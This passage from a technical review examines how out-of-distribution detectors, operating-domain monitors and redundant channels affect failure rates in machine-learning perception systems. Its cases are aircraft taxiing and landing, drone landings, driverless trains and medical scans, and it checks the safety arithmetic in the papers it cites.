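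The aircraft's speed limits how many images the network can use. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The network has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design allows 12 images in that time, about ten a second. The design also assumes hard braking. At half that deceleration, reacting and stopping would take 86 metres, leaving no time to detect the sign.

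### From a sign to an image

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign if seven or more images fail. If the network misses the sign in a share *p* of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the system would miss about 0.5 signs in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. An earlier version of the design accepted five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%. By this formula, it would miss 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

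The confirmation threshold also affects false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images that contain none, and these errors are independent. Over a ten-minute taxi, which has about 500 successive groups of 12 images, the system would raise at least one false alarm about one time in four. Requiring seven detections would cut this to one in 40, but it would also lower the permitted miss rate from about 12% to 8%.

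Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7% for each group of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. If this is a limit on every group, it seems to be a mistake. It would permit only two misses, although the system can confirm a sign with six misses. A network that met the 10% requirement exactly would exceed the limit in 11% of groups.

Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent test images to verify the miss rate. The calculation allows an error of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger one. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would require about 6,800 images. Both figures assume independent images, but successive images of the same sign are far from independent.

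### When the same sign is missed repeatedly

Pai acknowledges that successive video images are correlated, which breaks an assumption of the formula. But Pai argues that engineers use the formula only to set the requirements, and must then verify them on realistic, correlated images.

This defence works for the limit on missed signs but not for the limit on missed images. A network that misses the same 10% of signs in every image meets the 10% limit per image but still misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit on missed signs.

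A much weaker correlation can still push the system over the limit. Suppose low sun affects 1% of signs, and the network misses half the images in low sun and 9.6% in other conditions. The average miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system misses about 39 signs in 10,000, nearly 20 times the limit. Almost all of the missed signs are in low sun.

The independence assumption also makes very strict targets look easy to meet. If the same failure were classified as catastrophic and the other steps stayed the same, the limit per sign would be a million times lower, but the formula would still permit a miss rate of 1.6% per image, only about eight times stricter than before. A camera system with that miss rate could not be trusted to meet a catastrophic target, because a single persistent cause, such as dirt on the lens, would defeat all 12 images.

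Engineers therefore have to test the rate per sign directly. By the earlier rule of three divided by the limit, they need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs without a failure. This requires extensive taxiing, but far less than testing a catastrophic target would.

### What remains for the detector

Pai assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view resembles a no-entry sign, and that the network receives only images from its operating domain and training distribution. Other parts of the system have to keep unfamiliar images out. Pai does not say how many they may let through, but a limit can be derived from the same budget.

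If the network just meets its 10% requirement and misses on familiar images are independent, familiar signs use up 0.5 of the 2 permitted failures in 10,000. Suppose 1% of encounters are unfamiliar and the network then fails to confirm half the signs. The detector's false-acceptance rate per encounter can be at most

$$a = \frac{0.00015}{0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.03$$

or 3%. If only 0.1% of encounters were unfamiliar, the limit would be 30%. If the network missed every unfamiliar sign, the limits would be half as high.

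The usual risk chain also includes the chance that later layers fail, but here the pilot must not be counted again as a later layer. The failure is classed as minor, and so has a generous target, only because the pilot is also watching for signs. A rejection is also useful only if the crew is told about it, because the hazard analysis treats an unannounced loss of the warning as a failure.

### Daedalean's landing system

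Errors are more dangerous when a camera guides a landing. Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a camera-based landing guidance system and tested it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2020 and 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The networks are old now, but the report shows how the parts of a detector fit together.

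The camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runway, and software crops the image around it. Four more networks each estimate six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the cropped image, such as where its edges appear to meet. Conventional software uses the average estimate and the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. A filter smooths the results over time.

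The design checks for unfamiliar inputs in three ways:

- Satellite positioning and motion sensors show whether the aircraft is inside the permitted approach volume.
- Simple measurements of brightness, contrast, entropy and sharpness show whether the image is of normal quality.
- An uncertainty score combines the uncertainty that each of the four networks predicts with the amount by which they disagree. The detector rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

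The uncertainty score can reject an image that is difficult but familiar, such as one of a distant runway. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using only the disagreement among the networks instead. That would work only if the networks fail in different ways, but these four have the same architecture and differ mainly in their random starting values.

The most important unknown input for these four networks is a picture with no runway, which they receive when the first network makes a mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated the detector by plotting precision against recall. Recall is the share of unknown inputs that the detector rejects, so the false-acceptance rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that were unknown, and it changes with the proportion of unknown inputs in the test.

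They leave the threshold to be chosen with the whole system in mind, and suggest a high percentile of the training scores. At the 99th percentile, the detector would refuse about 1% of familiar images, or one every 17 seconds on average. The filter could probably bridge such short gaps, as long as the detector did not refuse several images in a row.

### Problems that the detector would not catch

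The flight tests consisted of two flights and 18 approaches in Florida in March 2021. The system performed well, including on a runway absent from its training data. On one approach, it slightly underestimated the aircraft's distance and height because the database gave the wrong runway width. No check on the image could have found this error, because nothing about the image was unusual.

The last approaches took place in failing light. The runway was barely visible in the final images, yet the system still gave useful guidance. A strict brightness limit would have rejected images that the networks could handle.

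Balduzzi and colleagues divided the permitted range of positions into 1,000 cells and found training or validation images in only about 700. The empty cells were mostly approaches too dangerous to fly for data collection. The position check accepts an aircraft in any of these empty cells, so only the uncertainty score could reveal that the networks have no real examples from there. Artificial images, which the count excluded, may fill some of the gaps.

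One runway also caused consistent errors in the validation data, probably because the training set contained too few similar images. Balduzzi and colleagues excluded it when they calculated their performance guarantee, because it would have distorted a later analysis. They disclose this, but it is a serious omission for a safety argument because the system will encounter unfamiliar runways in service. The guarantee therefore holds only if a detector rejects such runways.

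The guarantee also depends on a test set of a million images, which Daedalean did not have. Collecting one would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label it. Labeling images to test the OOD detector takes less work, since engineers don't have to mark the runway's exact position in each one.

### The detector as a condition of the guarantee

Daedalean also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes a project that ended in May 2021. The report's main example is a network that detects other aircraft.

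The report includes OOD detection in the safety assessment, along with uncertainty estimates, the tracking software and the level of rigour required for the network. Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs fit the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. The detector is therefore a condition of the guarantee as well as an extra layer of protection. If *g* is the guaranteed failure rate on familiar inputs, *λ* the share of inputs that are unknown and *a* the false-acceptance rate, then

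$$P(\text{failure}) \le g + \lambda a$$

when every accepted unknown counts as a failure. Improving the network lowers *g* but leaves the second term unchanged. A developer could halve the error rate on familiar runways and barely affect the total if most failures come from unknown ones.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's later guidance has overtaken both reports. The second version of its concept paper on machine learning, issued in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) discusses the objectives that concern monitoring.

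Developers should write requirements for both monitoring the operating domain and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so that the system can check that its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed. The system should also warn its users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. If the remaining risk is too high, developers should add another layer of protection.

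None of these objectives sets the share of unknown inputs a monitor may accept. The guidance proposes linking failure targets to model performance, but Pai finds that it doesn't explain how to derive the requirements or what values are acceptable. A developer would need a derivation like Pai's, with an added term for unknown inputs.

Under the guidance, the system should also disable a faulty machine-learning component and switch to a recovery system. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component may be switched back on after a rejection. If not, a single false rejection would end its use for the rest of the flight, much as SMIRK permanently ignores an object that its autoencoder has rejected. If so, the system could switch back and forth repeatedly, which is also undesirable near the ground.

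EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. The requirements are independent of any particular technology, according to Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*. Such rules seem unlikely to set a fixed limit for one kind of detector, so developers will probably still have to justify their own.

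### German flight trials

Torens and colleagues tested both kinds of monitoring at the German Aerospace Center's site near Cochstedt in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi about to land, and a network searched its camera images for people on the landing site, who were represented by mannequins.

The network's operating domain covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a set of permitted areas. The researchers based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement, without a risk target. They flew 12 flights and deliberately broke the limits on several, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand.

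| Measure | All labelled images | Images inside the operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct (precision) | 74% | 96% |
| Mannequins found (recall) | 51% | 87% |

Ignoring images from outside the domain cut the share of missed mannequins from 49% to 13%. The improvement depends on how far and how often the flights left the domain, so it would be smaller for an operator who rarely did. Even 13% is slightly above Pai's limit of 12.4% per image, which was for a minor failure, and landing on a person would be much worse. The drone could improve its chances by hovering and taking more images, but not if the same mannequin stayed hard to detect.

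A monitor that compares altitude or speed with a fixed limit is rarely wrong about whether the drone is inside the domain, as long as its sensors work. But it accepts every image taken inside the domain, however strange.

The researchers demonstrated this on the last flight by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image, then flying at a permitted altitude, speed and camera angle. The flight was therefore within the limits that the operating-domain monitor checks. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on other flights, but the share of pixels that lay on edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. A threshold between these values would have separated the two groups without error.

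This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all the blurred images come from one flight with one taped lens. The result also depended on measuring the right property, since three of the four measurements would have missed the blur.

The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot. In the proposed design, a rejection turns on a warning light, and the pilot checks the camera image. A false alarm about a person on the landing site would make the air taxi wait or go elsewhere, which is safe only while it has enough power and another place to land.

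### Checking whether the runway's corners fit

The monitors in the German trials look for unusual conditions. A check on the network's answer can also catch errors on images that seem ordinary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals.

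The network locates the four corners of a runway and predicts the uncertainty of each coordinate. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, given the runway's known dimensions. It calculates where the corners should appear from there and compares the results with the network's predictions. Four corners provide eight coordinates, but position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two extra coordinates let the software detect inconsistencies among the predicted corners.

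The software scales each disagreement by its predicted uncertainty and adds up the squares to get a score *s*. If the predicted uncertainties are right, *s* follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the false-rejection rate at a threshold *t* is

$$P(s > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good answers, and a threshold of 27.6 rejects one in a million. (The algorithm printed in the paper has its last comparison the wrong way round and would reject the good answers, but the accompanying text describes the test correctly.)

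Valentin and colleagues trained the network on LARD, a collection of runway images, and validated it on 1,261 images. The predicted corners were off by less than a pixel on average. To simulate a serious mistake, they moved the far end of every runway by 184 metres, copying an error the network had made on a real example. The scores for these altered answers were clearly separate from the scores for normal ones. They don't report a false-acceptance rate, and a rate for one large, artificial error would reveal little about smaller errors anyway.

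Very low false-rejection rates depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing its predicted standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, the threshold meant to reject 1% of good answers would reject about 4%, and the threshold meant to reject one in a million would reject about 68 in a million.

The check also misses errors that shift all four corners in the same direction by the same amount. The corners then look almost exactly as they would to a camera pointing in a slightly different direction, so a position exists that explains them and the score stays low. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and can't detect perfectly correlated errors at all. A parallel runway with the same dimensions would presumably pass too, because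 its corners fit together perfectly. Engineers would need a separate position sensor to catch this mistake.

### Three monitors on the same landing images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the task of finding a runway in a single image. They trained a small network on 6,410 artificial images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

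The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within a permitted landing cone. The OOD monitor, inspired by the one in the German trials, rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is unusual. The third monitor checks the network's features as Outside-the-Box does, using ranges from correct detections only. The network is counted as wrong if it misses the runway, marks something else or draws the box too inaccurately.

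Dario and colleagues report the errors caught, the errors missed and the correct answers refused, each as a share of all images. The table converts these into more familiar rates.

| Monitors | Images refused | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| OOD (image statistics) | 19.1% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
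| Network features | 10.6% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48.0% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. The refusal rates make this less impressive, since the operating-domain and OOD monitors together refused 35% of images and caught 37% of errors, about as many as refusing images at random would catch. Only the feature monitor did clearly better than chance, with errors nearly twice as common among the images it refused as in the whole test.

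The operating-domain monitor is still useful because it enforces the conditions for which engineers have evidence, whether or not a particular answer is right. The German monitor improved accuracy much more, presumably because those flights went far outside the permitted conditions. But engineers can't claim in a safety case that the landing monitor greatly reduces errors on images like these.

The OOD monitor did better on damaged images. The researchers applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths and left the position data unchanged, so the operating-domain monitor could not have detected the damage. The OOD monitor's correct and incorrect refusals add up to the share of damaged images it rejected, and the remainder is its false-acceptance rate.

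| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 19% | 2% | 0% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Fog | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| Frosted blur | 80% | 81% | 28% |
| Random noise | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor accepted almost no noisy images, but it accepted about 80% of images with mild or medium frosted blur, roughly the same share as for undamaged images. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, but did not change the image statistics enough for the monitor to detect it.

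Keeping the false-acceptance rate low could also mean rejecting many images that the network got right. In severe fog, the monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71% of all the foggy images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Whether it is acceptable depends on the airport and on whether the crew has another way to land. A pilot who gets control back in fog may not be able to find the runway either.

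The feature monitor was the best choice for ordinary images, but under severe noise it caught only 6% of the network's errors, while the OOD monitor caught all of them. Noise affects the network's features as well as its answers, so a monitor that relies on those features can fail along with the network. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the image first and using the feature monitor on images that pass.

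These monitors are deliberately simple and better ones exist, but Dario and colleagues say the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use. On undamaged images, all three monitors together caught about half the errors and refused 39% of the correct answers. Each step up aviation's severity scale requires a failure rate 100 times lower, so for now most of that reduction has to come from the network, from combining images over time, and from independent ways of finding the runway.

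## Driverless trains: obstacle detection with several independent channels

Several detectors that fail independently can meet a strict target even if each one is mediocre. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this idea to a driverless freight train with six detection channels. Each channel may miss 4% of obstacles, yet by the paper's calculation all six miss the same obstacle only about once in three billion hours, nearly 300 times better than the target. The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and the paper's proposed evidence for that is weak.

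### Six chances to see an obstacle

Driverless trains are already common on closed tracks. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025), a German article on detecting collisions, counts more than 80 fully automated metro lines in 48 cities. Main lines are harder to automate because people, vehicles and fallen trees can get onto the track, and the driver has to watch for them. At grade of automation 4 (GoA 4), where the train has no staff on board, a machine has to do this instead. It must detect obstacles far ahead, because a freight train travelling at 120 km/h, the highest speed in the assessment, takes 1.1 km to stop when braking at 0.5 m/s².

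Almost anything can end up on a track, so an obstacle detector has to react to objects that were not in its training data. If it misses one, the train carries on when it should stop, as it would after a false acceptance by an OOD detector.

Gleirscher and colleagues build their system from modules with two channels each. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and each has its own camera. A voter combines their results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. It also reports a fault if the channels disagree for long. Three such modules feed a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

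Under the same rule, any one channel can stop the train. If each channel wrongly reports an obstacle once in 100 hours, and the channels do so at different times, the train brakes needlessly about once every 17 hours. Gleirscher and colleagues don't calculate this rate. An emergency stop is a safer fallback for a freight train than for a car in traffic, because the signals keep other trains away. But frequent stops would make the line unusable.

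### The calculation

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that twice a day the train either meets an obstacle or receives badly degraded images. They follow each verdict through sensing, recognition, communication and voting with a Markov model, which gives every step a probability of failure. Sensor and voter faults turn out to matter very little, so the chance that a module misses an obstacle is roughly the product of its channels' miss rates:

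$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

All three modules have to miss the obstacle, which gives a hazard rate of

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

against a target of 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million hours. A single module would fail 1.3 times in 10,000 hours. (The paper prints 0.6, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Two modules would fail 2.1 times in 10 million hours, still twice the target, so the design needs the third.

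Solving the same formula for the miss rate shows how much redundancy relaxes the requirement on each detector.

| Independent channels | Highest miss rate per channel that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00012% |
| 2 | 0.11% |
| 4 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 10% |

The 4% is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published reports that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2%. Those reports concern image classification, but the formula requires a miss rate per obstacle.

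### How railways set the target

Railways call the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure its tolerable hazard rate. The European standard EN 50126-2, in the edition from SIST (2018), Slovenia's standards body, covers how to apply principles of acceptable risk and how to derive safety requirements. Three principles are well known:

- **As low as reasonably practicable.** This British principle requires a railway to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further measures outweighs the safety gained. *Is it safe enough* (2014), a railway safety conference paper, shows how engineers apply it with a matrix of probability and severity. Red risks are unacceptable, green ones are acceptable, and yellow ones call for any reasonable improvement. The paper notes a weakness, which is that the users of the matrix choose the values along its edges themselves.
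- **At least as good as the existing system.** Under this French principle, a new system as a whole must be no more dangerous than the one it replaces.
- **No noticeable addition to natural mortality.** This German principle starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. If someone is exposed to a train for 500 hours a year and a failure would certainly kill them, the limit is 2 failures in 100 million hours.

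European Union rules also require a company to show that it follows an accepted code of practice, compare its system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, applied these rules to the driving and incident-handling software of automated trains, leaving obstacle detection to another team. They found no similar system to compare with, so they estimated most risks explicitly. The first two limits below come from the EU rules, and the project added the others.

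| Severity | Consequence | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected, several deaths | 1 in a billion hours |
| Critical | Very few people affected, at least one death | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Marginal | Injuries only | 1 in a million hours |
| Insignificant | Possible minor injury | 1 in 100,000 hours |

Gleirscher and colleagues take their target from safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of four grades, because a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger-train collision. This amounts to choosing the "critical" row. They don't invoke any of the three traditional principles. They cite *Risk And Safety Analysis Of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation* (Rangra, Sallak and colleagues, 2018) for the number, though that paper's stated aim was to identify the challenges of setting such targets. They also cite a German project,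 ATO-RISK, that reached the same grade.

The choice is debatable, since a freight train can hit a full bus at a level crossing. But the calculated hazard rate would meet even the catastrophic limit, so the independence assumption matters much more than the choice of row. Gleirscher and colleagues say that radar and lidar could reduce the risk further. Under the British principle, a railway would have to add them if the cost were reasonable, even if it had already met the target.

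### Searching for obstacles that the network misses

To measure a channel's miss rate, Gleirscher and colleagues propose sorting images into classes. Two obstacle images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without any change in the network's output. The test then has four steps:

1. Calculate the classes of image that the network recognises as obstacles.
2. Draw random photographs from a large collection of obstacles on tracks until every class has appeared at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who buys packets until they have the full set of coupons.
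3. Imagine one more kind of obstacle, which the network misses and which makes up a given share of the collection. Calculate how many draws would almost certainly include it.
4. Make that many draws. If no missed obstacle appears, conclude that no such kind exists at that share.

For the conventional channel, a class is the set of images that take the same path through the software.

This method needs at least as many images as counting misses, although Gleirscher and colleagues present it as an alternative for when the permitted rate is so small that counting takes too many. If the missed kind makes up 4% of the collection, either method takes 74 draws to have 95% confidence of drawing it at least once, and waiting for all the other classes can only add more. The sample is small because redundancy permits a miss rate as high as 4%. The classes may still be useful for showing which kinds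 of obstacle the test has covered.

Neither method can find an obstacle that is absent from the collection. If nobody has photographed a mattress on a track, the test will not reveal that the network misses mattresses.

### Testing for independence

The two channels in a module have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and they exchange no data. This is good evidence against a shared electrical fault, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of software will miss different obstacles.

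For the software, Gleirscher and colleagues propose comparing the parts of an image that each channel relies on. An existing algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to a channel's decision. Engineers run both channels on the same images, record each channel's essential pixels in a grid, and apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two quantities are related. If the test finds a relation, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If it finds none, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the channels' misses as independent and multiply the miss rates.

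Two channels that rely on different parts of an image can still miss the same obstacle. With a person in dark clothes at dusk, one channel may rely on the outline and the other on the legs, but both may miss the person because the whole image has too little contrast. The test could also reject a good pair of channels. Two accurate detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their grids ought to be related.

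The test also compares only the two channels within a module. Six channels form 15 pairs, and only three of those pairs share a module. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the three modules as independent because they are "differently trained" and use different image-recognition software, but they don't propose a way to test this. Even if the channels in every pair were independent, that would not prove that the six channels rarely fail together.

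Counting joint misses would be more direct. About 1,900 independent encounters without a joint miss would let engineers show that a module misses at most 0.16% of obstacles, and collecting that many seems feasible with staged obstacles. Showing that all six channels together meet the target would require about 2.5 million encounters, which would take one train more than 3,000 years at two a day.

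### Fog and shared training data

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that bad weather can affect both cameras in a module, but they expect at least one channel to detect this. In thick fog, successive images are identical and show no clear shapes, and a snowstorm or sandstorm looks like white noise. The channel then reports a fault and the train stops.

This fog check is the part of the design most like an out-of-distribution detector. If 1% of obstacle encounters happened in fog that blinded all six channels, the check's false-acceptance rate for those cases could be no higher than 0.012%. Thick fog may be easy enough to recognise, but thin fog leaves shapes in the image, so the check might accept it even though the channels miss more obstacles than usual. The simple image monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images accepted 60% of those with mild fog.

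The table shows how different shared causes would change the result, with the other inputs unchanged. In the thin-fog case, each channel still misses 4% of obstacles on average, and the channels fail independently within each kind of weather.

| Shared cause | Missed obstacles per 10 million hours (target: 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003 |
| All modules share 1% of their misses | 13 |
| Thin fog in 1% of encounters, when each channel misses half the obstacles | 130 |
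| One obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that every channel misses | 830 |

The system meets the target only if no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 defeats all six channels. Shared training data make this hard. Three networks with different designs may all have been trained on the same photographs, and an object missing from those photographs would be new to all three. The conventional channels provide some protection because they don't learn in the same way, but their developers presumably tune them on familiar obstacles too. A lidar would probably add more protection than a seventh camera channel, since it can detect something on the track without recognising it.

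Car makers use the same kind of calculation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's method for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In its simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. The camera, lidar and radar each miss at most two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Assuming the sensors fail independently, Werling and colleagues calculate that the system will fail in about one encounter in 90,000. Supporting that figure by testing the system as a whole would take about 100 times as many encounters as testing the sensors individually.

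Most of the saving comes from assuming that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in those 1,000 encounters, the data would be compatible with a joint miss rate of 0.3%, about 270 times the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues call their calculation a first analysis, and they examine dependence between the sensors separately in their framework.

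### A 1% target for regional trains

The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025, set a much looser target for a driverless regional train. The train should fail to detect at most about 1% of the people or heavy obstacles on its track. The keynote talk *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) presents this target as a comparison with the existing system, under the heading "overall as good as driver". *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists the same 1% under explicit risk estimation.

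Comparing a machine with a driver is hard because nobody has agreed how good drivers are. Thomas and Conrad report that a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to fairly strict requirements. But they also cite an accident study that found drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, often because they can't see the obstacle in time to stop. A machine that prevented a third of collisions would match that, though the public might not accept it.

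The two projects' targets also use different units. With two obstacles a day, a 1% miss rate would mean about 8,300 missed obstacles in 10 million hours. That rate would meet the freight target only if the train encountered no more than one obstacle in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Zeller says the project measures failures per obstacle because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The per-obstacle target is at least testable, since about 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it.

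The safe.trAIn design uses more varied channels than the freight train does. A conventional detector and a learned one both use lidar, while another learned detector searches camera images for people and large objects. Other components locate the track and the train. Software then combines the results and their estimated uncertainties.

The project also developed an OOD detector called PROWL. It uses a large general-purpose vision network to store typical features for each kind of object in the operating domain, and flags parts of the image that match none of them. In Zeller's examples, it flags a shopping trolley and a signal box, which were not on the list of known objects. It can also flag a person in an unusual pose as unknown. That mistake is harmless if the train brakes for unknown objects on the track, whereas SMIRK's detector made the car ignore the construction worker. Flagging a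 signal box beside the track could cause needless stops, so the train also has to know where the track is. Zeller gives no false-acceptance rate for PROWL. Because PROWL uses camera images, fog could disable it along with the camera channel.

### What an assessor can accept

Independent assessors have to examine a train's safety case before an authority approves the train, but they have little guidance on machine learning. Röhrig (2025) reports on safe.trAIn for the certification company TÜV Rheinland in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*. The rules for the whole vehicle still apply, but the railway software standard EN 50716 advises against machine learning at all four safety integrity levels. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice and prove that the safety measures are effective enough for the required level. No ready-made set of measures exists for any level.

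Redundancy doesn't solve this problem. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129, the standard for railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A network that has never learned to recognise mattresses has a systematic fault, which recurs whenever a mattress appears. They therefore turn to UL 4600, which allows for errors remaining after imperfect training but sets no numerical limits for them. Assessors have no standard for deciding when six miss rates may be multiplied together.

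The safe.trAIn partners tried to organise the evidence instead. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of known problems with machine learning, such as wrong labels or unrealistic synthetic images. For each problem, developers set goals for the particular train, turn them into requirements they can check, and collect measurements to show that the problem is under control. The list in Zeller's talk has 22 entries, and none is specifically about several channels missing the same object. The project covers redundancy in a separate part of its safety argument.

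The partners did not complete a full safety case. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's report on the project, that this was never the aim. The partners planned to demonstrate the approach in simulation because test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange. According to Röhrig, a shortage of test data delayed even the sample safety case until near the end of the project, so assessors started on it late.

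*Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien* (2026) describes a continuing German project to define operating domains for automated trains, including track, surroundings, weather and operating rules, as a basis for test scenarios. This should make it clearer which conditions a test has covered, but the scenarios will still miss obstacles that nobody thought of.

*Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* recommends sensors that detect when a train has hit or run over something. These sensors can't prevent the first collision, but they could reveal an obstacle that every detection channel missed. The voters can't detect such a miss because the channels all agree, so the system records a clear track. Only a separate sensor or a later inspection would reveal the error.

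## Medical images: passing unfamiliar scans to a doctor

Hospitals usually fall back on a doctor, who reads the scan in place of the software. Doctors can read only so many scans and misread some, so the tolerable false-acceptance rate depends on how many doctors a hospital has to read scans and how accurately they read them. One published method keeps the rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%, by learning from doctors' labels. It needs hundreds of unfamiliar scans before it can start. The researchers who use 5% do not derive that limit from harm to patients.

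Scans can be unfamiliar in many ways. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* lists image artefacts, unusual anatomy, disease, departures from the scanning protocol and differences between scanners. A clerk can also send a knee X-ray to software meant for chest X-rays.

### Setting the threshold from doctors' labels

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) addresses the problem that developers have few unknown inputs before a product is in use. Its system collects these inputs and adjusts its threshold during use. It works with any unfamiliarity score.

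1. At first, the system sends every scan to a doctor, who records whether it is familiar or unknown.
2. Once the system has a threshold, it sends the doctor every scan it rejects and a random 20% of those it accepts.
3. After each scan, it estimates the false-acceptance rate that each possible threshold would give and adds a safety margin.
4. It picks the loosest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is no more than 5%.

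Without the random checks, doctors would not find the unknown scans that the system accepts. Suppose they find 190 unknown scans among those the system rejects and two among the accepted scans they check. They check one accepted scan in five, so those two represent about ten, and the estimated false-acceptance rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

The margin shrinks as doctors find more unknown scans. In the experiments it was

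$$\psi = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\left[\ln\ln(0.75\,cN) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]}$$

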